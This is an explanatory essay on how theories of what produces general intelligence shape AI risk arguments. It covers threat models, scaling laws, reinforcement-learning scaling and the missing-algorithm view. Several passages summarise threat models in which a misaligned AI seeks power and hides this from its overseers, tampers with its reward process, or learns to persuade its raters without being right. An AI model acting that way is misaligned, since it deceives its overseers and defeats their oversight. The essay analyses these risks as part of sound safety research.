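# How assumptions about what produces general intelligence shape AI risk arguments

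## Threat models and the theory of intelligence inside them

In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model is a story about how AI could cause a catastrophe, starting from today's world. Researchers use threat models to decide which technical problems to work on and which policies to recommend. Any such story needs some idea of how the dangerous system comes to exist, and that idea depends on a theory of what general intelligence consists of and what it takes to produce it. Authors often leave this theory unstated. This matters because a safety measure that suits one way of building AI may have no effect on another.

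Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, but definitions differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. As an illustration, it describes a machine that reliably does better in one year than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts would do in ten years, working on one problem with the technology of 2010. A system could outperform every individual scientist and still not qualify as ASI.

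The most capable general systems today are built around large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and developers train them in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or from an automatic check, such as running a program the model wrote. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training uses. Pretraining used to take the most compute, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages have begun to match or overtake it.

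A trained model on its own only turns an input into an output. To have it fix a program or book a flight, developers add a scaffold, or harness, which is software that provides tools, memory, a loop for planning and acting, and sometimes other models to work with.

### Development models and risk models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah split a threat model into two parts to help alignment researchers choose which problems to work on. The development model explains how people build AGI. The risk model explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Shah was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and the announcement *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* lists a talk of the same title for 14 February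 2021.

One of Shah's examples starts from a utility maximiser, an agent that compares possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on some measure. Power, survival and resources help with almost any measure, so such an agent has reason to seek them (this is called instrumental convergence). The risk model is specific enough to suggest remedies, such as building agents that optimise only mildly, penalising large side effects, or having the system learn its measure from human behaviour. But the example doesn't explain why anyone would build such an agent. The slide gives no estimate of how likely AGI is to fit the description, only a shrug emoticon and a note that there is no development model.

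Shah thought AGI could plausibly arise from deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) or from language models, but both have the opposite gap. We can identify the training method and the data, but we have no account of why a network that plays games or completes sentences would do catastrophic harm, so we have no way to choose a remedy.

Shah's own attempt at a complete threat model is about bad generalisation. Neural networks train on diverse tasks and develop general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah called the first half, about how the AI is developed, debatable but more likely than not. Remedies follow from the two halves together: training on the right objective, inspecting the network to see which concepts it learned, searching for cases where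 it generalises badly, choosing different data, or having the system fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar situations. Most of these would hardly apply to an AI hand-written as a set of explicit rules.

Shah deliberately uses "AGI" loosely, to mean any powerful AI system, but insists that both halves of a threat model, the development model and the risk model, use the same notion of it. This requirement is easy to violate. If the development model explains how we get a system that can do most office work, and the risk model requires one that can outwit governments, each may be sound, but the threat model doesn't explain how we get the more capable system.

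The slides conclude that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half. In November 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed ten published and unpublished threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review*, and the problem of a missing development model came up again. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI breaks the case for catastrophe into six claims, gives each a probability conditional on the ones before, and arrives at about 5% by 2070. The reviewers valued the breakdown but objected that Carlsmith never explains how the dangerous systems come about, and that the report gives little support for its 65% estimate that building them will become possible and affordable. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, a reader whose theory of intelligence suggested 30% instead, and who changed nothing else, would get about 2.3%.

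Ajeya Cotra's threat model states assumptions that Carlsmith's does not. It assumes that companies race, that they take only obvious precautions, and that one recipe, pretraining followed by human feedback on diverse tasks, scales far enough to produce models that can advance science. Only the last of these is an assumption about intelligence. The reviewers praised the model's clarity but wondered whether the recipe was an unnecessary detail, since any method that yields a competent, creative planner would produce a similar threat. The review does not test whether the argument depends on the recipe.

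Shah's threat model, first published in the review, is meant to apply whichever technique produces AGI. It replaces the details of training with a crude search: start from random settings, change them slightly, keep the change if the program then does better on the training task, and repeat a very large number of times. Shah contends that any technique that reaches AGI will have much the same safety properties as this search if four conditions hold: the search is large, feedback is frequent and informative, the space of possible programs is rich, and a high score requires powerful capabilities. A bigger language model would meet these conditions, as would a network that learns tens of thousands of tasks at once or a crowd of agents in a complex environment. The reviewers thought the threat model would probably still apply if the most likely path to AGI changed. They also noted that leaving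 out the details makes it harder to judge how likely the danger is with present methods.

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a companion piece from DeepMind, sets out the threat model the team found most likely, assuming that misaligned AI does cause a catastrophe. The development model is scaled-up deep learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback and few further fundamental innovations. In the risk model, training partly rewards the wrong behaviour and partly instils goals that differ from the intended ones in new situations. A system then plans towards an unintended goal, seeks power and hides this from its overseers, while important people fail to understand the warning signs.

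The team concluded that researchers agree about the sources of risk more than their disagreements suggest. Some of that agreement may come from a shared starting point. Where the ten threat models specify how the AI learns, it is by deep learning or by training on a reward signal. Steven Byrnes, for one, expects AGI to come from a learning method that nobody has discovered yet, but none of the ten explicitly involves such a method.

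The arguments can also be sorted in other ways. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) diagrams contested hypotheses and the connections between them. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between human misuse and AI misalignment and classifying threats by the coalition behind them, meaning any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. People who fear small coalitions worry about decentralised AI, while those who fear large ones worry about centralised AI. Ngo's scheme leaves open how AGI comes about, but the answer affects which threats are plausible, because a small coalition can only build AGI for itself if AGI is cheap.

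### Four routes to general intelligence

A route is an account of what will produce general intelligence. It is the core of a development model, which may also contain assumptions about companies, money and politics. Four routes underlie most current arguments.

On the scaling route, developers can reach AGI with existing methods, mainly by adding compute and data. The main evidence is that performance has often improved along approximate power laws as developers increased model size, data and compute together. DeepMind's 2022 threat model takes this route but allows for a few new ideas.

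The missing-algorithm route is based on the assumption that current systems lack some way of learning or reasoning that general intelligence requires. Extending current methods would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to discover the missing piece. The result would be a new paradigm, a family of methods with a different basic learning algorithm and training recipe.

The recursive self-improvement argument depends mainly on AI's ability to do AI research. Once AI systems can do much of the work of designing better ones, each generation speeds the arrival of the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme form, an intelligence explosion, in the 1960s.

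On the scaffolding route, the underlying model may stay roughly as it is, and general intelligence comes from what developers put around it: tools, long-term memory, procedures for checking its work, and teams of models that divide up a job.

The four resemble, without quite matching, the pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe.

| Route | Nearest pathway in *From AGI to ASI* | Main uncertainty, according to Genewein and colleagues |
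|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Scaling compute, models and data | How gains in scale translate into gains in capability |
| Missing algorithm | Algorithmic paradigm shift | New paradigms, and the bottlenecks they bring, are very hard to predict |
| Recursive self-improvement | Recursive (self-)improvement | No historical precedent exists; capability could explode, taper off or do anything in between |
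| Scaffolding | Partly the formation of group agents, partly the evolution of the current paradigm | Abilities that emerge from many interacting agents are poorly understood |

The largest difference is that DeepMind's pathways run from AGI to superintelligence, whereas a route begins with today's systems. A person can therefore expect scaling to produce AGI and self-improvement to lead from AGI to superintelligence. DeepMind's scheme also has no separate pathway for tools and scaffolding. Genewein and colleagues treat these, along with longer memory and continual learning, as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI without additions. Whether that consensus supports the missing-algorithm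 route depends on how large an addition must be to count as a new algorithm.

*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) lists the same four pathways but classifies search at the time of use under paradigm shift, while Genewein and colleagues discuss it as part of the current paradigm's evolution. Nick Bostrom's earlier list in *Superintelligence* (2014), as recounted in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), included whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces alongside self-improving AI. The first three have largely dropped out of the argument about language models.

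Routes to general intelligence can combine. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several pathways at once, with gains on one helping the others, and suggest that researchers would put more effort into new paradigms if scaling stalled. For example, scaling could produce a model good enough to do research, a scaffold could organize many copies of it into a research team, and that team could find the missing algorithm. An argument about such a future may still depend on just one of these steps, so it is useful to identify which one.

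### Timelines, takeoff speeds and the difficulty of alignment

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from how it will be reached. Two people who believe in scaling may give dates a decade apart because they disagree about how long investment and electricity supply can keep growing. Someone who thinks AGI requires an undiscovered algorithm may expect the discovery next year or in fifty years.

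Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Recursive self-improvement is naturally associated with the fast end because a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders noticed. But someone could accept recursive self-improvement as the route and still expect a takeoff that lasts decades. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might fizzle out because nobody can evaluate the results quickly enough, or because each further step demands rapidly growing resources.

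The route to general intelligence also doesn't determine how hard alignment is. The DeepMind team agreed on scaled-up deep learning as the route and on the main sources of danger, but reported that researchers still disagreed about how difficult the alignment problem is and even about what would count as solving it.

### What a route settles

The route to AGI determines, or at least strongly affects, five things: how much AGI costs to build, and therefore who can build it; how suddenly it arrives; which part of the system holds the capability; where its goals come from; and whether evidence from today's models applies to it.

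The link between threat models and theories of intelligence is clearest in cost. Genewein and colleagues argue that if progress relies solely on scaling, funding may become a major bottleneck, but if new algorithms or self-improvement drive it, spending can grow more slowly than capability and funding may be only a minor obstacle. If progress is expensive, only a few firms and states can take part. A cheap algorithm could let many more take part, but the missing algorithm, once found, might not be cheap to run.

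Suddenness here means how little warning there is before AGI, not how fast takeoff is afterward. Scaling is the only DeepMind pathway with historical data that forecasters can fit, and even there, a particular ability may improve unevenly while compute grows smoothly. A true paradigm shift is nearly impossible to forecast. Scaffolding could produce smaller surprises, when someone finds a better way to use a model that has been available for months.

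Where the capability is located determines what can be inspected, guarded or switched off. If general intelligence comes from scaling, the capability is mostly in the weights, a file that a thief could copy. If it depends on a missing algorithm, the main thing to protect may be an idea that fits in a short paper. If it comes from scaffolding, testing the model alone will understate what the full system can do. If it comes from recursive self-improvement, attention shifts to the research process, where the most consequential system may be one that the developer never sells.

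AI systems can also get their goals from different sources. A scaled-up language model gets its dispositions from human text and from the behaviour that later training rewarded. An agent built on a future algorithm might get them from a reward function that its designers write. A scaffolded system gets part of its direction from instructions and from the way its components check one another. If AI systems design their successors, flaws in one generation's goals could pass to the next.

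How much we can learn about AGI from present experiments depends on what produces general intelligence. If AGI is a larger version of current models, researchers experimenting on those models are studying an early form of it, but if AGI depends on an undiscovered algorithm, they might be studying a different kind of machine. In one of the ten threat models in DeepMind's review, Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would interfere with the process that delivers its reward. They state that the argument does not cover supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, so whether it applies can depend on how a system is trained.

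### A test of dependence

One can test whether a conclusion depends on a route by changing the route, holding every other premise fixed, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

The argument that a few firms will build AGI, so governments should regulate their data centres, has roughly four premises. The first is that AGI requires an amount of compute that only a few firms can afford. The others are that this compute sits in large facilities regulators can find, that regulators can impose conditions on whoever runs them, and that conditions on those firms would address most of the danger. If AGI comes from scaling up compute, the first premise almost restates that assumption, and the conclusion holds if the other three premises do.

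Suppose that a missing algorithm produces AGI on modest hardware. The regulators are as competent as before and the data centres as visible, but the first premise is false, so the conclusion no longer follows. The argument fails because the algorithm needs little compute, rather than because it is new. It would hold again if the algorithm needed as much compute as today's methods.

If general intelligence comes from recursive self-improvement, data centres are only a partial point of control. AI systems doing research would still have to run experiments, and Genewein and colleagues expect these to grow larger, so the first movers may well need big data centres. But rules written around one giant training run could miss the computing power a firm uses for research, which would matter more. Each improvement that delivers the same capability for less compute would also let smaller developers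 follow. If general intelligence comes from scaffolding, a few firms may still train the strongest models while thousands of others assemble them into more capable systems. Data centres remain a point of control as long as the models run there, but a much weaker one if the weights can be downloaded and the assembled system runs on ordinary rented machines.

The premise about compute also supports arguments for less intervention. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records the argument that AGI needs massive, specialised infrastructure and therefore cannot spread rapidly, so society will have time to observe and respond. An undiscovered algorithm that could produce AGI with little compute would undermine both this argument and the case for regulating data centres.

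A conclusion that fails the test has lost one argument, but others may still support it. For example, there are reasons to regulate data centres that have nothing to do with AGI. We also cannot always hold everything else fixed, because cost, warning time and the source of goals tend to change with the route to general intelligence. In such cases it helps to name the premise that changed, as with the cost of the algorithm above.

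The test applies equally to critics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* treats the intelligence explosion as the foundation of the case for existential risk, and objects that no AI architecture has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Even if that objection were right, it would not apply to the threat model that DeepMind's team settled on in 2022, which assumes scaled-up deep learning and involves no self-improvement. The objection applies directly to *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which models AIs that build successively more intelligent AIs.

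## General intelligence from compute and data

The scaling hypothesis holds that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they train with enough compute on enough varied data. People who argue about it often mean different claims. The weakest is that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute and data. A stronger claim is that lower error brings general capability. The strongest is that current language models need only more compute and data to become AGI. Most of the measurements are of prediction error, but the risk arguments depend on the claim that lower error brings general capability.

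### From chess to GPT-3

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge of the subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

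The essay supports relying on compute, but it doesn't imply that today's methods are sufficient. Progress in speech recognition took new methods as well as more computation, as the field moved from systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistical models and then to deep learning. Sutton also wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing doesn't fit that description well.

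In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging in size from 768 parameters (weights) to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of one) that actually came next. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, over several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the parameters cut loss by about 5%, as long as data and compute weren't limiting the model. The shape of the network mattered very little by comparison. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must do so before loss reaches zero.

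In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that this was the start of a path to AGI. GPT-3's loss was about what earlier scaling curves had predicted. The model could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern conceded that the curves can't be used to predict which abilities each further drop in loss will bring, and that few people could have foreseen what GPT-3 could do from standard benchmarks.

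### The loss formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which stays above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

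The results implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but it did better on a wide range of tests.

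Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them, and rounding made the printed constants less accurate. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a different text collection separately and got 0.353 for both exponents, close to the corrected values, though it forced the two to be equal.

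Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the formula gives these predictions (the totals come from unrounded terms):

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited size, A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Limited data, B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
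| Predicted loss with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The larger model in the last row would take about a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. With the corrected constants, its loss is about 4% lower. The geometric average of the probability assigned to the right next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. Further scaling could also remove almost a third less loss from Chinchilla under the corrected constants than under the original ones. The formula does not predict what the larger model could do as a result of the extra 1.3 percentage points.

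Such formulas can be extrapolated further in some cases than in others. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small particle physics models and predicted the loss of five later models, trained with up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%. For language models, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of one collection of training runs, Chinchilla's error on the most distant predictions was about six times the replacement's, but when they were fitted to the full collection, the two did about equally well. Loss therefore falls predictably, but the prediction errors matter when a hundredfold increase in compute reduces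 loss by only 4%.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Developers no longer scale only pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning that trains models to write out chains of thought became a new focus in 2024.

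This counts against the claim that language models need nothing else, at least if "language model" means a system trained only to predict text. A defender can reply that reinforcement learning is an old, general method that also improves with compute. That seems fair, but if "scale" is expanded to include each new kind of training, it becomes hard to say what evidence would refute the hypothesis.

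Reinforcement learning also follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training models, mostly on maths problems with checkable answers. They tracked the pass rate R on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and it followed an S-shape:

R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

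R₀ is the initial pass rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and K is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the result at 100,000.

The ceiling, K, depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised K from 0.52 to 0.61. A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore reflect a fixable detail of the method. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve does not predict how well the model will do other work.

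Developers can also use more compute while the model is in use, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for a business plan.

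In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare adding compute to reinforcement learning with adding compute when the model is used. A gain that took 100 times more compute during use typically took 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Ord argues that developers could make such large increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from a very low base. In the summary *How well does RL scale*, he concludes that scaling compute will bring less progress than people might have thought, which lengthens timelines, and that more of the progress will raise the cost of each use.

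Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that extra compute at the time of use is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve. It objects that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra thinking had made possible. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support Epoch AI's point about efficiency. If the training recipe affects both how fast a model learns and how good it can get, a ratio taken from a few early reasoning models may not hold for later ones.

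### What the cost and pace of scaling imply

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that multiplies spending almost a hundredfold in five years. Few organisations can match that spending or hide data centres of that size, so compute thresholds and chip controls suit the scaling route.

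But builders are scarce only at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The cost of training a model to a given level falls for similar reasons. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help make a weapon, the period with few builders may last only a few years. If the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else's defences, it stays with the leading builders for as long as they keep their lead.

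By contrast, Steven Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that AI built on an undiscovered algorithm could reach human level after training on about one gaming chip, and that tens of thousands of actors could then train a superintelligence.

The argument about concentrated power requires one builder, or one alliance, to get well ahead and keep its best system for itself. Having few builders isn't enough, because several companies could build AGI and compete to sell it without any of them necessarily gaining power over the others or over governments. Computation at the time of use makes the scenario of a single leader keeping its best system more plausible. When a model does better the longer it runs, an owner with more chips gets a more capable AI from the same weights. Stolen weights are therefore less useful to a thief with little hardware.

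Scaling gives companies a reason to race for capital as well. A developer whose budget must multiply every year needs investors, who want to know that the next model will be better and won't arrive long after a rival's. Smooth scaling curves offer some assurance in advance, which nobody can give about an undiscovered algorithm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. But high costs don't necessarily lead to racing. They could also lead to mergers, state ownership or a funding shortage that slows everyone, and governments might race just as eagerly over a cheap algorithm.

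Investors expect a return, and the obvious way to earn it is to sell a general model to as many customers as possible, some of whom will want to do harm. Shah and colleagues name misuse and misalignment as the two main problems for technical safety work, and their example of misuse is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Their remedies include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, and limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Because developers sell each generation on the way to AGI, misuse can become serious before AGI arrives. This risk comes more from the business model than from scaling itself. A company could use its model in-house instead of selling it, while people could misuse an AGI that anyone could train at home even if nobody sold it.

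#### Whether smooth loss means smooth danger

A more reassuring inference is that if capability grows gradually with scale, weaker systems should provide warning by failing safety tests or causing smaller accidents before a stronger one can cause a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues rely on a version of this argument, assuming that general capability won't jump far when compute and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test safety methods on each generation and prepare for the next few increases in scale. This assumption doesn't cover how fast capability will grow in calendar time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts improvements in method as well as hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Even without sudden jumps in capability, governments could therefore have little time to react.

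Danger can also rise suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. Suppose a harmful project takes 50 steps, an AI agent must get every step right, and its errors are independent. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step completes the project 0.5% of the time. At 95% reliability it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but steady improvement in small skills can still suddenly change what an agent accomplishes. Evaluators who measured reliability at each step would anticipate the change, but people waiting for a minor disaster might get no warning.

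### Data limits

One common objection is that developers will run out of text. Compute-efficient training needs data to grow about as fast as the number of parameters. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Chinchilla used. Making a model larger can't compensate for limited text indefinitely. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the model in the table with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text.

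Repeating or paraphrasing text extends the supply of training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models of 14 and 30 million parameters to fit a scaling law that allows for this, and predicted the losses of models of up to 600 million parameters with a typical error of about 8%. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for both repetition and differences in data quality. In its experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the standard scaling law predicted lower losses at high compute than the models achieved. Forecasts that ignore the quality of the remaining text are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

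Genewein and colleagues think models may overcome the data shortage by training on data from their own activity, in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already does some of this, since the model generates the attempts it learns from. The data limit is therefore more serious for pretraining than for tasks a model can practise.

### Whether lower loss means more capability

The blogger nost made the clearest early statement of this objection in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). nost granted that loss would keep falling, perhaps to the true randomness of text, and that a model which understood every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost questioned how quickly scale would produce those abilities, because useful gains in intelligence might need ten times more scale or 10^100 times more, and most of the important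 abilities might appear only when loss was very close to its minimum.

nost's evidence was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks after extra training on examples of each task. Either the tests badly underestimated GPT-3, or the added size had bought very little. nost predicted that larger models would be useful but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and by the time of publication no longer fully endorsed the whole post.

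Later evidence on the link between loss and capability is mixed. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, loss alone predicted how well small models did on other tasks, whether the training text was repeated or paraphrased. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting performance on particular tasks from loss has generally been harder. Performance on many tasks improves with scale, but on some it gets worse, and on others it gets worse before recovering. The link holds often enough to expect more capable models, but it has too many exceptions to predict which dangerous ability will appear at which scale.

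Mathematical results from 2026 show that nost's prediction was wrong as a forecast about AI systems. It is harder to judge as a claim about pretraining alone, because leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning and use far more computation before answering.

### The imitation ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the claimed limit that existing human knowledge places on systems trained to predict human text. A perfect predictor would reproduce human errors, and nost observed that much of the task is working out which abilities the current writer lacks and making the mistakes that writer would make. The ceiling would still be high, because to predict all of its training text, a model would have to translate between any two languages that some linguist can translate between, and argue like each of the world's leading economists. Such a model could surpass every individual without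 knowing anything new to humanity as a whole.

Training on problems whose answers a program can check rewards a model for being right, even if no person has ever written down the solution. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go this way, by playing itself. A language model, however, starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining, and reinforcement learning might only make it more reliable at things it could already do.

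In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training by giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They trained two models, of 14 and 12 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. The most common result was that a trained model did better than the original on its first attempt but solved fewer problems over 1,024 attempts, so it had become more reliable and less varied. On BoxNet, a reasoning task where the original models rarely succeeded, training instead increased the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51% for the larger model.

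Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that one model used before and after training. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show whether these strategies were new, since a strategy that the original model used in 1% of attempts would be missing from them 85% of the time. According to the paper's theory, coverage can widen without any new strategies, because training can make a rare but valid approach common enough to appear. The training runs were also short, at 200 steps compared with 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, so they are weak evidence about the most advanced models.

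The mathematics of late 2026 is a much stronger test, since no human had the answers. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including an OpenAI proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force added, can become infinite in finite time. They also list a formally checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems.

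These results refute the imitation ceiling for AI systems as developers now build them, because a system confined to what humans already knew could not have produced them. They don't show what pretraining could do alone, or how much reinforcement learning, long computation, the software around the models, and the people who worked with them each contributed. The proofs may only recombine known techniques, but much human mathematics does too, and a ceiling high enough to allow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis offers little reassurance about risk. In 2025 Shah and colleagues assumed that nothing fundamental would stop the current paradigm at the human level, and in mathematics that assumption now looks right.

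Mathematics is unusually favourable to this kind of training, though. A proof checker is fast, cheap to run and almost never wrong, so developers can train a model against it and use it to sort good attempts from bad ones. Nobody has anything comparable for choosing a company's strategy or judging whether a treaty will hold. The outcome may take years, and nobody can try again. For such tasks, the training score has to come from human raters or other models. What these judges can recognise could then limit the model's performance, and the model might learn to persuade them instead of being right.

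Skills learned on checkable problems might carry over to problems that can't be checked, but the evidence from smaller models is discouraging. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same maths problems, the models' performance on many unrelated tasks moved in opposite directions. Byrnes's own standard for AGI is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, which largely involves decisions that nobody can check in advance.

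Dangerous abilities also differ in how easily their results can be checked. An attempt to break into a computer network either works or fails, so training can improve hacking much as it improves mathematics. It is far harder to check whether a new AI system is safe to release. If models keep improving fastest on tasks with checkable answers, they may become superhuman at some kinds of attack well before they are much help in judging whether their successors are safe.

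## General intelligence from a missing algorithm

Someone who founds a company learns much of the job by doing it, from a few mistakes that nobody scored. According to the missing-algorithm view, AI will need a different learning algorithm before it can do the same. Some supporters of this view expect the algorithm's rules for learning to be fairly simple, though a system that follows them could still end up knowing an enormous amount.

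Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, calls this algorithm the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that discovering it would lead to superintelligence suddenly, cheaply and with almost no warning. Many people who share his doubts about language models conclude instead that there is little to fear for a long time.

### What language models might lack

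Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the best known in the AI risk literature. As Byrnes describes it, a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little hardware. Byrnes expects a similarly sharp rise but thinks self-improvement is unnecessary. He argues that an AI able to do excellent AI research will already have a general competence that carries over to every other field, so the critical step will have happened earlier.

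Byrnes's own candidate is "brain-like AGI", an algorithm that somebody either copies from the human brain or reinvents. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes says that language models get their power mainly by imitating what people did in similar situations in their training text. He thinks the brain gets its power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. A brain-like AGI would start out knowing almost nothing and work things out for itself. Byrnes restated his view of language models in July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*.

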